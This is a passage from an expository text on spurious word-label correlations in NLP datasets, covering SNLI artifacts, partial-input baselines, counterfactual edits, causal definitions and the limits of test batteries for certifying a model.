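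The frequency f cancels out, so the same preference skews rare and common words equally. Replacement draws go through the same procedure, so they don't change the proportions. If r is 0.1 and the source supplies 1,000 examples with the word, the collector keeps 500 positive and 450 negative ones, which makes p 500/950, or about 0.526.

In a finite dataset, the observed share will vary around p. If the word occurs n times, the variance of that share is p(1 − p)/n, which equals (1 − r)/((2 − r)²n). The paper's formula squares the fraction (1 − r)/(2 − r)², which appears to be a slip. With no bias, the squared version would give a variance of 1/(16n) instead of 1/(4n). The slip doesn't affect the paper's statistical test, which uses the correct value for an unbiased word.

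The test checks whether the observed share is too far above 0.5 to be chance. Among 28,000 words, many will look skewed by luck, so the paper applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level of 0.01 by 28,000. For a word that occurs n times, the observed share then counts as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 by about 4.96 standard errors, or 4.96/(2√n). For r = 0.1, the expected share reaches this threshold at about 8,900 occurrences, where the test has an even chance of detecting the bias. The chance rises to 90 percent at about 14,000 occurrences.

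| Chance of discarding a negative example (r) | Expected positive share | Occurrences at which the expected share reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 220 |
| 0.2 | 0.556 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.526 | 8,900 |
| 0.05 | 0.513 | 37,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.503 | 970,000 |

Collecting more data in the same way does not reduce the bias, because the share stays at 1/(2 − r) however large n becomes. Larger datasets deviate more from a competency problem only in the sense that more of this bias becomes statistically detectable.

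A detectable correlation may be of little use to a model. A rule that predicted the label from a word with a share of 0.526 would be right only slightly more often than a coin toss. But many weak correlations can be useful together, and real datasets also contain much stronger ones.

### Words that give away the label in SNLI

Much of the evidence comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, the premise is a photo caption and the hypothesis is what a crowd worker wrote in response to it. The task is to decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each caption, so an unbiased word should appear with each label a third of the time.

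Gardner, Merrill and colleagues found a very large number of words that fail this test. "Nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" are associated with contradiction, "outdoors" and "person" with entailment, and "vacation" and "competition" with neutral. Earlier researchers had found many of these by ranking words by how strongly they predict a label and excluding rare words with arbitrary cutoffs. The new test also accounts for how often a word occurs, so it detects common words with a slight skew toward one label. The words with the strongest statistical evidence for the neutral label were "to" and "for".

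Single words reveal the label more strongly in hypotheses written by language models than in those written by crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the same instructions as SNLI's workers and had them write hypotheses for a third of the training captions. GPT-4 very often contradicted a caption by putting people in a swimming pool. "Swimming" occurs 16,281 times in its training hypotheses, 92 percent of them contradictions. In the matching part of SNLI, the most frequent giveaway word for contradiction, "sleeping", occurs 1,747 times. A simple classifier using only ten words got over 60 percent of the labels right on each machine-written dataset, but barely beat the most basic guess on SNLI. Those models date from 2023, and newer ones may be more varied. Still, testers who now use language models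 to write edits have reason to check whether the model overuses one way of changing the label.

A correlation in the data does not show that models use it. *Competency Problems* tests whether they do with two trained models, one for SNLI and one for RTE, a smaller inference dataset. Each model received a single word as the premise or hypothesis, with the other sentence left empty. For each label, the paper compares the model's average probability for that label on the 50 words most strongly associated with it and on the 50 least associated. In RTE, the average for entailment was 2.2 percentage points higher on the strongly associated words. In SNLI, it was 14.7 points higher for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The paper attributes the small effect in RTE to the dataset's size, about a hundredth of SNLI's.

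This shows that the models learned the correlations, but not that they depend on them in ordinary use. A model given only one word may rely on it, yet ignore the same word when given two full sentences. The researchers acknowledge that such inputs are unnatural. They also point to a subset of SNLI that earlier work selected as "ambiguous" and found to produce models that generalise better. This subset contains far fewer correlated words than a random subset of the same size. That fits their view, although the subset may also produce better models for other reasons.

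One of their own results weakens the claim that every such correlation is spurious. They examined the parsing problem from the contrast-set study, which is to decide whether a prepositional phrase attaches to a verb or a noun. They found that many verb-preposition pairs predict the attachment, and suggested that the parser's reliance on these pairs could explain its low consistency on the problem. But they exempted some pairs, such as "have" with "of". A phrase that begins with "of" can attach to "have" only in archaic or odd sentences, so the correlation reflects English grammar rather than a quirk of the dataset. This example involves a pair of words rather than a single word, but it shows that a simple feature can be a legitimate clue.

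### What local edits do to the correlations

If people edit the examples in a biased dataset and label the results, the edited data may be less biased, depending on two probabilities. Among edited texts that contain a given word, the edit sensitivity s is the probability that the label changed, and e is the probability that the editor added the word.

Call the distance between a word's positive share and 0.5 its bias. Proposition 1 of the paper, in its corrected form, implies that

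bias after editing = (1 − e) × (1 − 2s) × bias before editing.

(The version in the conference proceedings states a different condition, based on a faulty proof.) The result is zero in only three cases: the word had no bias to begin with, e = 1, or s = 1/2. If e = 1, editors added every occurrence of the word, which is hardly possible for a whole vocabulary. The only practical option is s = 1/2, where edits change the label half the time.

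Suppose the editors never add the word with a share of 0.526. If their edits never change the label, the share stays at 0.526. If the edits change the label half the time, the share falls to 0.5. If they always change the label, it falls to 0.474, an equal bias in the opposite direction.

In the contrast set for BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, the median edit sensitivity across words was 0.429. Many words in the original questions were skewed towards "yes", but after editing almost all were within the range expected by chance. In the contrast set for the IMDb film reviews, every edit changed the label, so the sensitivity was 1.00 for every word, and the edited reviews were about as skewed overall as the originals. Both results agree with the formula, but two datasets are a weak test. BoolQ's sensitivities also varied widely around a mean of 0.348, so for some words the edits seldom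 changed the label.

The proof assumes that the presence of a word, the editor's choice to change it and the change of label are all independent of one another. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues call these assumptions very strong and say that human edits of language cannot realistically meet them. For example, an editor who wants to make a favourable film review hostile may type "terrible", so the word and the negative label appear together. They therefore treat the proposition as guidance, recommending that editors change the label about half the time, independently of which words they change, and keep checking the resulting statistics.

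A battery that keeps its pivots rules out somewhat more than the edited texts alone, since no rule based on a single word shared by a pivot and its label-changing edit can label both correctly. The pair may not rule out a rule based on a word that the editor changed. If "Sydney" always replaces the correct city in the scorer's battery, the rule "reject if the answer mentions Sydney" passes every pair. To rule this out, the tester also needs questions to which Sydney is the right answer.

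When texts have thousands of features, a random sample almost never contains two that differ in just one, so it provides little evidence about how often changing a single word changes the correct label. Editing supplies such pairs, and those with different labels at least set a minimum for how often so small a change should affect the label.

### When a standard check finds nothing

Researchers often look for spurious features by hiding part of the input. For example, they train a new model on the hypotheses alone and test it on other hypotheses without their premises. If this partial-input baseline beats guessing, the hypotheses contain clues to the label that have nothing to do with inference. On SNLI it gets about 70 percent right.

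Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, warned against the reverse conclusion, that a dataset is sound because the baseline fails. They built a version of SNLI in which a code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis together reveal the label.

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
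| **Premise has C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **Premise has E** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

A model that sees both sentences can score 100 percent by memorising nine combinations, without understanding either sentence. Each code word appears equally often with each label, so a model that sees only one sentence cannot use the code, and the code words satisfy the condition for a competency problem. A dataset can therefore be free of single-word correlations and still let a model succeed by using a rule unrelated to the task.

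The code is artificial, but Feng and colleagues found something similar in SNLI itself. Their classifier got 88.3 percent right with both sentences and 70.1 percent with the hypothesis alone. When they added the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis, accuracy rose to 74.6 percent. The gain equals 15 percent of the "hard" items, which the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. In one of these, the premise is "A young boy hanging on a pole smiling at the camera" and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying". The model correctly predicted a contradiction from the hypothesis and the word "camera", apparently because similar training captions described children smiling at cameras.

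Feng and colleagues call such patterns artifacts because the extra word looks useless to people. For "camera" this is debatable, since people do tend to smile for photographs. But knowing this does not replace reading the premise, and the usual baseline could not have found the pattern. Feng and colleagues also think it infeasible to list every possible cheat and test for each one, because anyone who could write down all the necessary tests would already have a set of rules that solves the task. Dataset builders therefore also face the problem of unlisted rivals.

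Dataset builders still draw the conclusion the paper warned against. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two language models had F1 scores between 21 and 29 percent without the premise, where guessing would give about 33. It concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts and requires reasoning over both sentences. But if the measure averages F1 over three equally common labels, a model that always gave the same answer would score about 17. A model that mostly answered "neutral" when it saw no premise would score between 17 and 33, whatever clues the hypotheses contained.

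### Whether models that could ignore the context do so

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a successful partial-input baseline that models trained on the full input must rely on the same clues. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They selected SNLI items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had got right, since these are the most likely to contain clues. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For instance, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" is false when the premise puts the girl in a lush green field, and true when the premise moves her to the Sahara. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would give the same answer as before and be wrong.

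They made 300 such items, 50 for each possible change of label. A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI data had the following accuracy on them.

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 0.42 | – | 0.78 |
| Contradiction | 0.90 | 0.78 | – |

The average is 0.73, compared with 0.91 on the original test set. The model also got about 75 percent right on another 300 items from a related task, in which a further sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. A word-counting model got only 16 percent right on the SNLI items. So the RoBERTa model mostly did use the premise. But the paper's title overstates the result, and so does its statement that accuracy was consistently above 70 percent. The model was right only 42 percent of the time when the new premise made a neutral hypothesis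 true. With 50 items, that figure is uncertain by about 14 points either way, but it is still well below the others.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) reached a more qualified conclusion from a wider study of 10 datasets and 15 models. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues replaced one part of the input, such as the premise, with the same part of a randomly chosen example. The new pair is almost always unrelated, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should switch to "neutral". Models often switched, even on datasets with many correlations, but the rate depended on the task and the data. GPT-3 switched less often when its prompt contained more worked examples, although its accuracy on ordinary test items rose.

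This method is easy to automate but lenient. A model could pass by answering "neutral" whenever the two sentences share no subject matter, without working out what either implies. Srikanth and Rudinger's edits are a harder test because their new premises are usually about the same scene.

The same question arises for multiple-choice tests, since language models can often pick the right answer from the options alone. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, paired questions that have the same two options but different correct answers, so that a model looking only at the options could do no better than chance. Twelve models kept nearly the same ranking on these 820 questions as on the original test, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.91. This is good evidence that none of them owed its rank to such shortcuts, but weaker evidence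 that none used them, because the ranking would not change much if all the models used them to a similar degree.

Answering correctly without seeing the question may not be a fault. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave GPT-5 only the answer options from a school science test, and it chose correctly 55.7 percent of the time. They also read 180 explanations that three other models wrote while doing the same task. The models sometimes relied on superficial cues, such as one number looking "messier" than the rest, but they also ruled out options that were factually wrong or tried to guess the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one in meaning 83 percent of the time if it chose the correct answer and 9 percent of the time if it chose a wrong one. The researchers treat the explanations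 as soft evidence, because a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. Still, the result suggests that strong models can do well when given only part of an input by using the knowledge that the test was meant to measure.

Programs that detect machine-written text can respond very differently to the same clue. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) found that every human-written abstract in one benchmark contained a double space, while only 2 percent of the machine-written ones did. They then gave machine-written abstracts from three such benchmarks the line breaks, spacing and punctuation marks typical of the human-written ones, without changing a word. As a control, they made the same kind of edit with the formatting typical of machine-written abstracts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first detector's average score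 for "machine-written" fell by 0.20 to 0.27 more than in the control. A second detector's score fell by 0.12 to 0.14 more, and a third's barely changed. Statistics about the benchmarks could not have revealed these differences between the detectors.

### Which claim the case against certification needs

Three claims in this debate are easy to confuse: that every correlation between a word and a label is spurious, that any such correlation might be spurious, and that a given model relies on such a correlation.

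Whether every correlation is spurious depends on what one thinks a language task is and on how one defines "spurious". The example of "have" and "of" is already a problem for the claim that they all are. A much safer claim is that any correlation might be spurious, which means only that the data alone do not show which correlations a model may properly use. Someone who knows English can see that "of" is a good guide to attachment and "sleeping" is a poor guide to contradiction, but the two look alike in a table of word counts. Whether a model relies on a word is a separate question that requires testing that model.

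The case against certification requires only that any given correlation might be spurious. To certify the Canberra scorer, a developer has to exclude rules that combine truth with length, tone or sources. Even if some correlations in the training data are legitimate, the developer still has to show which ones, and the scorer's test results do not contain that information. The case against certification therefore holds even if the view that every single-word correlation is spurious is false.

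The case also doesn't require evidence that the scorer relies on a spurious feature, because the burden of proof for a certificate lies with whoever issues it. Such evidence is needed to claim that a model lacks the concept, and Srikanth and Rudinger's results show that this claim can be unfair when it rests on the training data alone.

Evidence that models rely on spurious features does affect how large the catch-all should be, because a tester could reasonably give the surviving rivals very little probability if such reliance were rare. The experiments do not suggest that it is rare. RoBERTa missed about a quarter of the edited items, even though it usually used the premise, and two of the three text detectors responded to formatting unrelated to who wrote the words.

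## Causal objections to that argument

Under the competency condition, each label is equally common among the texts that contain a given word. Several researchers have objected that these frequencies do not show whether a correlation is harmful. They think one should ask whether changing the word would change the correct label. A perturbation test checks whether such a change alters the model's answer, so this dispute bears on which edits belong in a battery.

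### Words that predict without mattering, and words that matter without predicting

Eisenstein makes the objection with a small artificial grammar that generates restaurant reviews. Each review names a dish ("the pizza" or "the sushi"), followed by a verb phrase ("was" or "wasn't") and an adjective ("delicious" or "disappointing"). The sentiment depends only on the verb phrase and the adjective.

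The grammar picks the dish and the sentiment together, and a number α between −1 and 1 sets how closely they are linked. Favourable pizza reviews and hostile sushi reviews each have a probability of (1 + α)/4, and the other two combinations each have a probability of (1 − α)/4. With α = 0.4, these probabilities are 0.35 and 0.15.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Sushi | 0.15 | 0.35 |

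Half of the reviews are about pizza, and 0.35/0.5, or 70 percent, of those are positive. Yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes a review's sentiment, so the label is counterfactually invariant to the dish. The correlation exists because these reviewers like pizza. Other reviewers might prefer sushi, which would make α negative and mislead a model that had learned to rely on the dish.

The grammar also lets reviewers state their opinion directly ("was delicious") or negate the opposite adjective ("wasn't disappointing"). Suppose they do each half the time, in both positive and negative reviews. Then "was", "wasn't", "delicious" and "disappointing" all meet the competency condition. But changing only the verb phrase or only the adjective always flips the sentiment.

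A tester who looked for suspicious words by counting would therefore flag "pizza" but not "wasn't". The tester could not tell from the counts that editing "pizza" should leave the answer unchanged, while editing "wasn't" should change it.

Eisenstein also thinks *Competency Problems* blames data collectors for too much. If reviewers state their opinion directly 90 percent of the time, and there are equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, then 90 percent of the reviews with "delicious" are positive. It would be odd to call the reviewers' habit of being direct a bias. A larger grammar has more such habits, and they would all have to balance exactly for a word to be uncorrelated with the label, so he expects nearly every word to correlate with it.

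He still keeps the condition, but recommends concentrating on words that predict the label and, under a plausible causal model, do not affect it. This is a sensible priority for single words, but it would miss the code words that Feng and colleagues planted in SNLI, which predict the label only in pairs.

Eisenstein also concedes that neither approach distinguishes "wasn't" from "delicious". Many researchers became interested in spurious correlations because models used negation to predict contradiction. But negation does affect the label, so a causal test cannot show that it is irrelevant.

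### Necessary features and sufficient features

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, deal with negation by using two quantities from the theory of causation. For a feature x and a label y, averaged over the contexts in which x might occur, they are:

probability of necessity = P(the label would stop being y if something else replaced x, given that x is present and the label is y)

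probability of sufficiency = P(the label would become y if x were put in, given that x is absent and the label is not y)

The replacement is a random alternative that fits the sentence. For example, the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". Replacing "not" with "also" removes the contradiction, so "not" is necessary here. But "not" is not generally sufficient for a contradiction. The premise leaves open whether the differential will interest economists, so it contradicts neither the hypothesis that it will nor the hypothesis that it will not.

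An actor's name in a film review is usually neither necessary nor sufficient for the review's sentiment. Replacing the name leaves the sentiment unchanged, and adding it to a hostile review doesn't make the review favourable. Joshi and colleagues give the director Steven Spielberg's name as an example. They add that context can make a name matter, as in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic".

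To estimate necessity, they had a language model replace features in 20 examples and then labelled the results themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for high word overlap between premise and hypothesis, and 0 for punctuation. Twenty examples give only rough figures, but the gap between negation and punctuation is large enough to be believable.

Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. They admit that this may be too strict for language. Context can change the effect of almost any word, so no word is sufficient in every context, and every feature is at least slightly spurious under this definition. That is close to the conclusion of *Competency Problems*. In practice, they would treat a feature as non-spurious if its sufficiency is high, but they do not say how high.

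In Eisenstein's balanced grammar, the definition also gives "wasn't" a sufficiency of 1 for the negative label and a spuriousness of 0, although half of the reviews that contain it are positive. This happens because the only positive reviews without "wasn't" are those with "was delicious", and changing the verb phrase always makes them negative. The definition considers only texts that do not already have the label, so it doesn't measure how well a word determines the label on its own.

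Necessity is more useful to a tester, because it separates two kinds of feature that need different tests. If a feature is irrelevant, the tester can change it and check that the answer stays the same. But changing "not" will often change the correct answer, so a changed answer may be right. To test whether the model treats "not" as enough for a contradiction, the tester has to keep "not" and change the rest of the sentence until the correct label is different. This introduces new words and constructions, which may cause other errors.

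Joshi and colleagues tested whether a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI, a large inference dataset, accepted a hypothesis merely because it shared most of its words with the premise. On MNLI pairs where doing so would be a mistake, the model was right 93.6 percent of the time. On similar pairs from HANS, a test set designed to expose this error, it was right 56.2 percent of the time. But HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", so some of the errors may come from difficulty with the passive voice rather than from reliance on shared words.

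### Balancing too little and too much

Balancing single words can still leave misleading combinations of words. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, an opinion paper, Roy Schwartz and Gabriel Stanovsky give an example with four training texts:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets the competency condition. Balancing single words in this way is not enough, because a model could either learn what the words mean or memorise the four pairs. A model that memorised them would mislabel "not very good", which contains the "positive" pair "very good", and would have no basis for labelling "good" by itself.

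Balancing pairs of inputs can remove the information needed to learn the task. Suppose the task is to answer 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Neither input predicts the answer alone, but the two together determine it. Balancing the pairs would require adding examples that give each pair of values the opposite answer, and the inputs would then no longer predict the answer. More generally, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all information about the label.

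Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and keep the useful ones. Eisenstein's grammar gives a reason to doubt it, because the size of a combination of words does not indicate whether it affects the sentiment. The single word "pizza" doesn't affect the sentiment and the combination "wasn't delicious" determines it, but a longer combination, such as a dish and the day of the week, could be as irrelevant as "pizza".

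Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that complete balance would be undesirable, because readers depend on default assumptions. Someone who is asked "Who is the president of the U.S.?" will normally answer for the present day, not for 2019 or the television series *The West Wing*. People also assume that a person who receives a gift is happy, although some gifts are unwelcome. A model trained on data that balanced out these regularities would lack knowledge it needs when a text omits something. They accept, however, that balancing removes some artifacts and can help models generalise.

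They would prefer models to abstain or ask for more information when a text is unclear. They gave a sentiment model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could come from a pleased or a disappointed viewer. The model classified it as positive with 99.99 percent confidence. As they say, one sentence doesn't show how common the problem is, but a battery of only clearly positive or clearly negative items would never reveal it.

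### A standard for tests of understanding

The best defence of the competency condition is that it is a standard for testing understanding, not for predicting well. *Competency Problems* made this defence before these objections appeared. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues call a word like "amazing" "a red herring that must be controlled for" in such a test.

On this reading, the condition is a rule for designing tests. A teacher can make half of the statements on a true/false exam true, so that a pupil who always answers "true" gets only half marks, without believing that half of all statements are true. Likewise, if a test set meets the condition and has equal numbers of both labels, any rule that looks only for the presence of one particular word will be right exactly half the time.

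This answers several of the objections. It doesn't matter that natural text rarely meets the condition, because people can construct a test that does. The condition also doesn't require a model to ignore "not", since in Eisenstein's balanced grammar a model has to use both the verb phrase and the adjective to do better than guessing. The loss of default knowledge is also less serious in a test set than in training data. But Gardner, Merrill and colleagues say that models "presumably" need balanced data for training as well, and Schwartz and Stanovsky's objection still applies to training data.

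However, a test can meet the condition and still be a poor test of understanding, as the code words in SNLI show. The condition isn't strictly necessary either. A test in which "amazing" is usually positive can still expose a model that relies on the word, if the test includes enough items like "not amazing" and the tester scores those separately.

*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) offers a causal standard instead. If fluent speakers all rely on the same properties of language to do a task, their performance depends only on those properties. In English, for example, the form of a verb depends on whether its subject is singular or plural. This standard applies to the speaker or the model rather than to the dataset. Edits can test it directly, but only once someone knows which properties fluent speakers use.

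### What the tester has to know already

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a formal version of the requirement that irrelevant edits should not change a model's answer. Let Z be something that should not influence the prediction, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

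f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Veitch and colleagues call a model counterfactually invariant to Z if its prediction for an input would be the same whatever value Z had taken (apart from cases with zero probability). The definition does not specify what Z should be. In one of their examples, a model predicts a film's star rating from a written review, and its prediction changes when "Hugh Grant" replaces "Adam Sandler". The edit changes the apparent genre from comedy to romance. Veitch and colleagues say that whether it is reasonable to use genre to predict sentiment depends on the application, and that each analyst has to decide.

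Researchers decide which correlations are spurious in different ways. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviews 287 papers on the subject and finds that only 12 of them (4 percent) used a causal definition of "spurious". Far more judged a correlation by whether it would hold on new data (44 percent), whether it was relevant to the task (36 percent), whether it was harmful (28 percent) or whether a person would use it (18 percent). Some papers used more than one criterion.

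The criteria can conflict. Bell and Wang point out that the brightness of the night sky predicts the range of the tides, because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the brightness would not change the tides, so the correlation is spurious in the causal sense. But it is stable, and a model that used it might predict the tides fairly well. They conclude that whether a correlation is spurious usually depends on what the developer wants as well as on the data.

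The same is true of the Canberra battery. The correct verdict is still "accept" after the citation is deleted because the developer wants a scorer that judges only whether the claim is true. Another developer might want to accept only answers that readers can check, and would label the same edited answer "reject". The scorer's results cannot show which developer has the right label.

So the test depends on the tester knowing the correct answer after each edit and guessing which irrelevant features the model might have learned. An expert who reads every edited item can judge the correct answers one at a time. But a tester who automatically swaps film titles in 10,000 reviews relies on the general claim that titles do not affect sentiment, and the sentence about *Titanic* is an exception.

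Some guidance for testers explicitly calls for this knowledge. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) includes a checklist that tells developers to use clinical expertise to flag features that are implausible causes of the outcome, such as an instrument that surgeons happen to use mainly at one stage of a disease. The checklist then tells them to vary possible confounders in a controlled way and check whether the model's predictions change.

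### Whether causal knowledge reduces the number of rivals

The argument from surviving rivals might seem weaker if the tester knows what determines the correct label and how the misleading correlations arose, because far fewer rules may then deserve attention. Eisenstein gives some support for this by arguing that how often people use certain words together is more likely to change between settings than what the words mean. A rule based on "pizza" could therefore fail at another restaurant, whereas a rule that relies on the meaning of "delicious" would fail only if that meaning changed. The tester can reasonably spend more effort on the "pizza" rule.

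But this knowledge is about the task, and the tester wants to know about the model. The dish has no effect on sentiment, yet a model trained on reviews where 70 percent of the pizza reviews are positive can improve its predictions on them by using the dish. Knowing that a feature is irrelevant shows that a rule based on it is wrong, but the model may still have learned it. For the Canberra scorer, working out what makes an answer correct rules out none of the 2,047 rivals that passed the five items and only helps the tester choose which ones to test next.

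The causal picture may also be wrong or incomplete. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, show the harm this can do when developers balance training data. They trained models to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5, and added a strip of red or blue noise whose colour was correlated with the label. On images without that correlation, the models' accuracy was 71.7 percent. It rose to 88.0 percent after they balanced the labels across the two colours.

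They then added a green cross whose position was also correlated with the label, and again balanced only the colours. On images where neither clue predicted the label, accuracy was 64.7 percent, and in the worst group it was 55.5 percent. A developer who knew about the colours but not the cross would have thought the data was balanced. Likewise, a model that relied on the cross could pass a test battery that changed only the colours.

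The missing factor can be hard to find even when the results suggest it exists. Schrouff and colleagues also trained models to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour is correlated with perceived gender. Balancing the two raised accuracy in the worst group from 31 to 67 percent, still well below the overall accuracy of 84 percent. Further experiments suggested that another factor was involved, but the researchers found no other strongly correlated attribute. They thought several small effects or something unrecorded might be responsible. The catch-all problem therefore also arises in describing the data.

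What invariance requires of a model also depends on the direction of cause and effect. Veitch and colleagues compare two tasks. In one, a review's text influences how many readers mark it as helpful. In the other, the reviewer's opinion of a film, recorded as a star rating, influences the text. If a model that predicts helpfulness is invariant to the review's tone, its predictions must be independent of tone across all reviews, at least if tone and helpfulness are correlated only through a common cause. If a model that predicts star ratings is invariant to genre, its predictions must be independent of genre among films with the same rating. These requirements generally conflict. A developer who trains a model to meet the wrong one may discard useful information or fail to make the model invariant.

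A tester can include this uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that after a pass, the probability that the model follows f\* is 0.98 if the causal picture is right and 0.5 if it is wrong. The overall probability then reaches 0.95 only if the tester is at least about 94 percent sure of the picture. If the tester is 80 percent sure, the overall probability is about 0.88. A long battery of tests therefore cannot make up for serious doubt about what the edits ought to do.

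The underdetermination therefore remains, but part of it now lies in the tester's assumptions. That is some progress, because the tester can check those assumptions without using the model. People who don't know what the tester expects can label the edited texts. This would be a larger version of Joshi and colleagues' exercise with 20 examples. If people often change the label after an edit that was meant to preserve it, the tester's causal assumptions need correcting.

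A passing result cannot replace this check, because the tester used the picture to decide which answers are correct. If the picture is wrong about an edit, a model that follows f\* will fail that item, and a model that shares the tester's mistake will pass it.

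## How test edits are chosen, and which rivals they miss

A battery can expose a rival only if at least one of its edits makes the rival answer wrongly. So even when every label is correct, the result depends on which edits someone thought to make. People wrote most of the early edits by hand, so their habits determined which features varied. Newer methods let a program choose the edits, or train extra models to find inputs worth testing.

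### The edits people tend to write

Much of the evidence about how people choose edits comes from edits written for training rather than testing. Crowd workers made the smallest changes they could that would change a text's correct label. Developers then trained models on the originals and the edits together, hoping the contrast would teach the models what makes a label correct. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used grammatical rules to sort the edits in two such collections into six types. The counts below include both the original and the edited texts.

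| Type | What the editor does | Example | SNLI | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | adds or removes a negation | "A dog is *not* fetching anything" | 200 | 683 |
| Quantifier | changes a number or quantity | "many children" to "three children" | 344 | 414 |
| Lexical | swaps a few words for others of the same grammatical kind | "swimming" to "running" | 1,568 | 1,737 |
| Insert | only adds words | "the *tall* man" | 1,462 | 536 |
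| Delete | only removes words | "the lazy person" to "the person" | 562 | 44 |
| Resemantic | replaces a short phrase | "saw" to "had just met" | 2,760 | 1,866 |

Negation accounts for about 3 percent of the SNLI examples. A battery of 50 edits drawn in the same proportions would contain no negation edit about 22 percent of the time (0.97^50). In that case, a rival that goes wrong only on negated sentences would pass without being tested on any. Deletions make up less than 1 percent of the BoolQ examples.

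Joshi and He then trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on separate sets of 1,400 SNLI examples. Each set was half originals and half edits of a single type. For comparison, they also trained it on 1,400 unedited examples. The table shows each trained model's accuracy on each type of edit, averaged over five runs.

| Trained on | Lexical | Insert | Resemantic | Quantifier | Negation | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
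| Unedited data | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Resemantic edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions gave 79.3 percent accuracy on insertions but 55.0 percent on negation, well below the 69.3 percent from training on unedited data. This is probably because the text that editors leave unchanged appears with both labels. If an editor changes "eating" to "drinking" in a sentence about two children, the words "two children" occur once with each label and so look irrelevant, although changing "two" to "three" would also have changed the answer. The results were milder on BoolQ, where training on lexical edits improved accuracy on all five edit types that Joshi and He tested.

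They also derive the effect in a simple linear model. Some features have a stable relationship to the label, and others predict it only in the training data. The editors change only some of the stable features. According to the paper, if the edited features carry less than about 0.767 of the stable features' total strength (measured by the squared length of their average values), training on the edits gives a larger error than training on unedited data.

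The exact figure may be too high. If a is the edited share, the error under the paper's stated assumptions appears to be 1/6 without edits and (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)) with them. The two errors are equal when a is 0.5. With either figure, editing a small part of what matters can lead to a larger error than editing nothing.

### What the training results imply for tests

All of this concerns training. Testing a model does not change it, so leaving negation edits out of a battery does not make the model worse at negation. The 0.767 threshold also does not indicate how many kinds of edit a battery needs.

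The experiment shows that success on one type of edit can be a poor guide to success on another. The insertion-trained model scored higher than the model trained on unedited data when tested on insertions (79.3 to 74.9), but scored lower, by a wider margin, when tested on negations.

Variety also seems to matter more than quantity. When Joshi and He kept the total at 1,400 examples but included more types of edit, accuracy rose on MNLI, an inference dataset that covers more kinds of text than SNLI. Adding more edits from the same collection helped much less, and with more than about 2,000 examples, models trained on unedited data did better. Joshi and He suspect that the extra edits stopped adding new types. If so, a tester who collects twice as many edits from the same people may rule out few additional rivals.

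The habits also show up in the edited texts. In the SNLI collection, hypotheses with a negation word were even more likely to be contradictions after editing than before. Models trained on the edits did worse on MNLI items where such a word appears without a contradiction (55.7 percent, compared with 63.3 percent for models trained on unedited data). In a test, the same habit would let the rule "contradiction if the hypothesis contains 'not'" pass, just as always using Sydney for the wrong city lets "reject if the answer mentions Sydney" pass.

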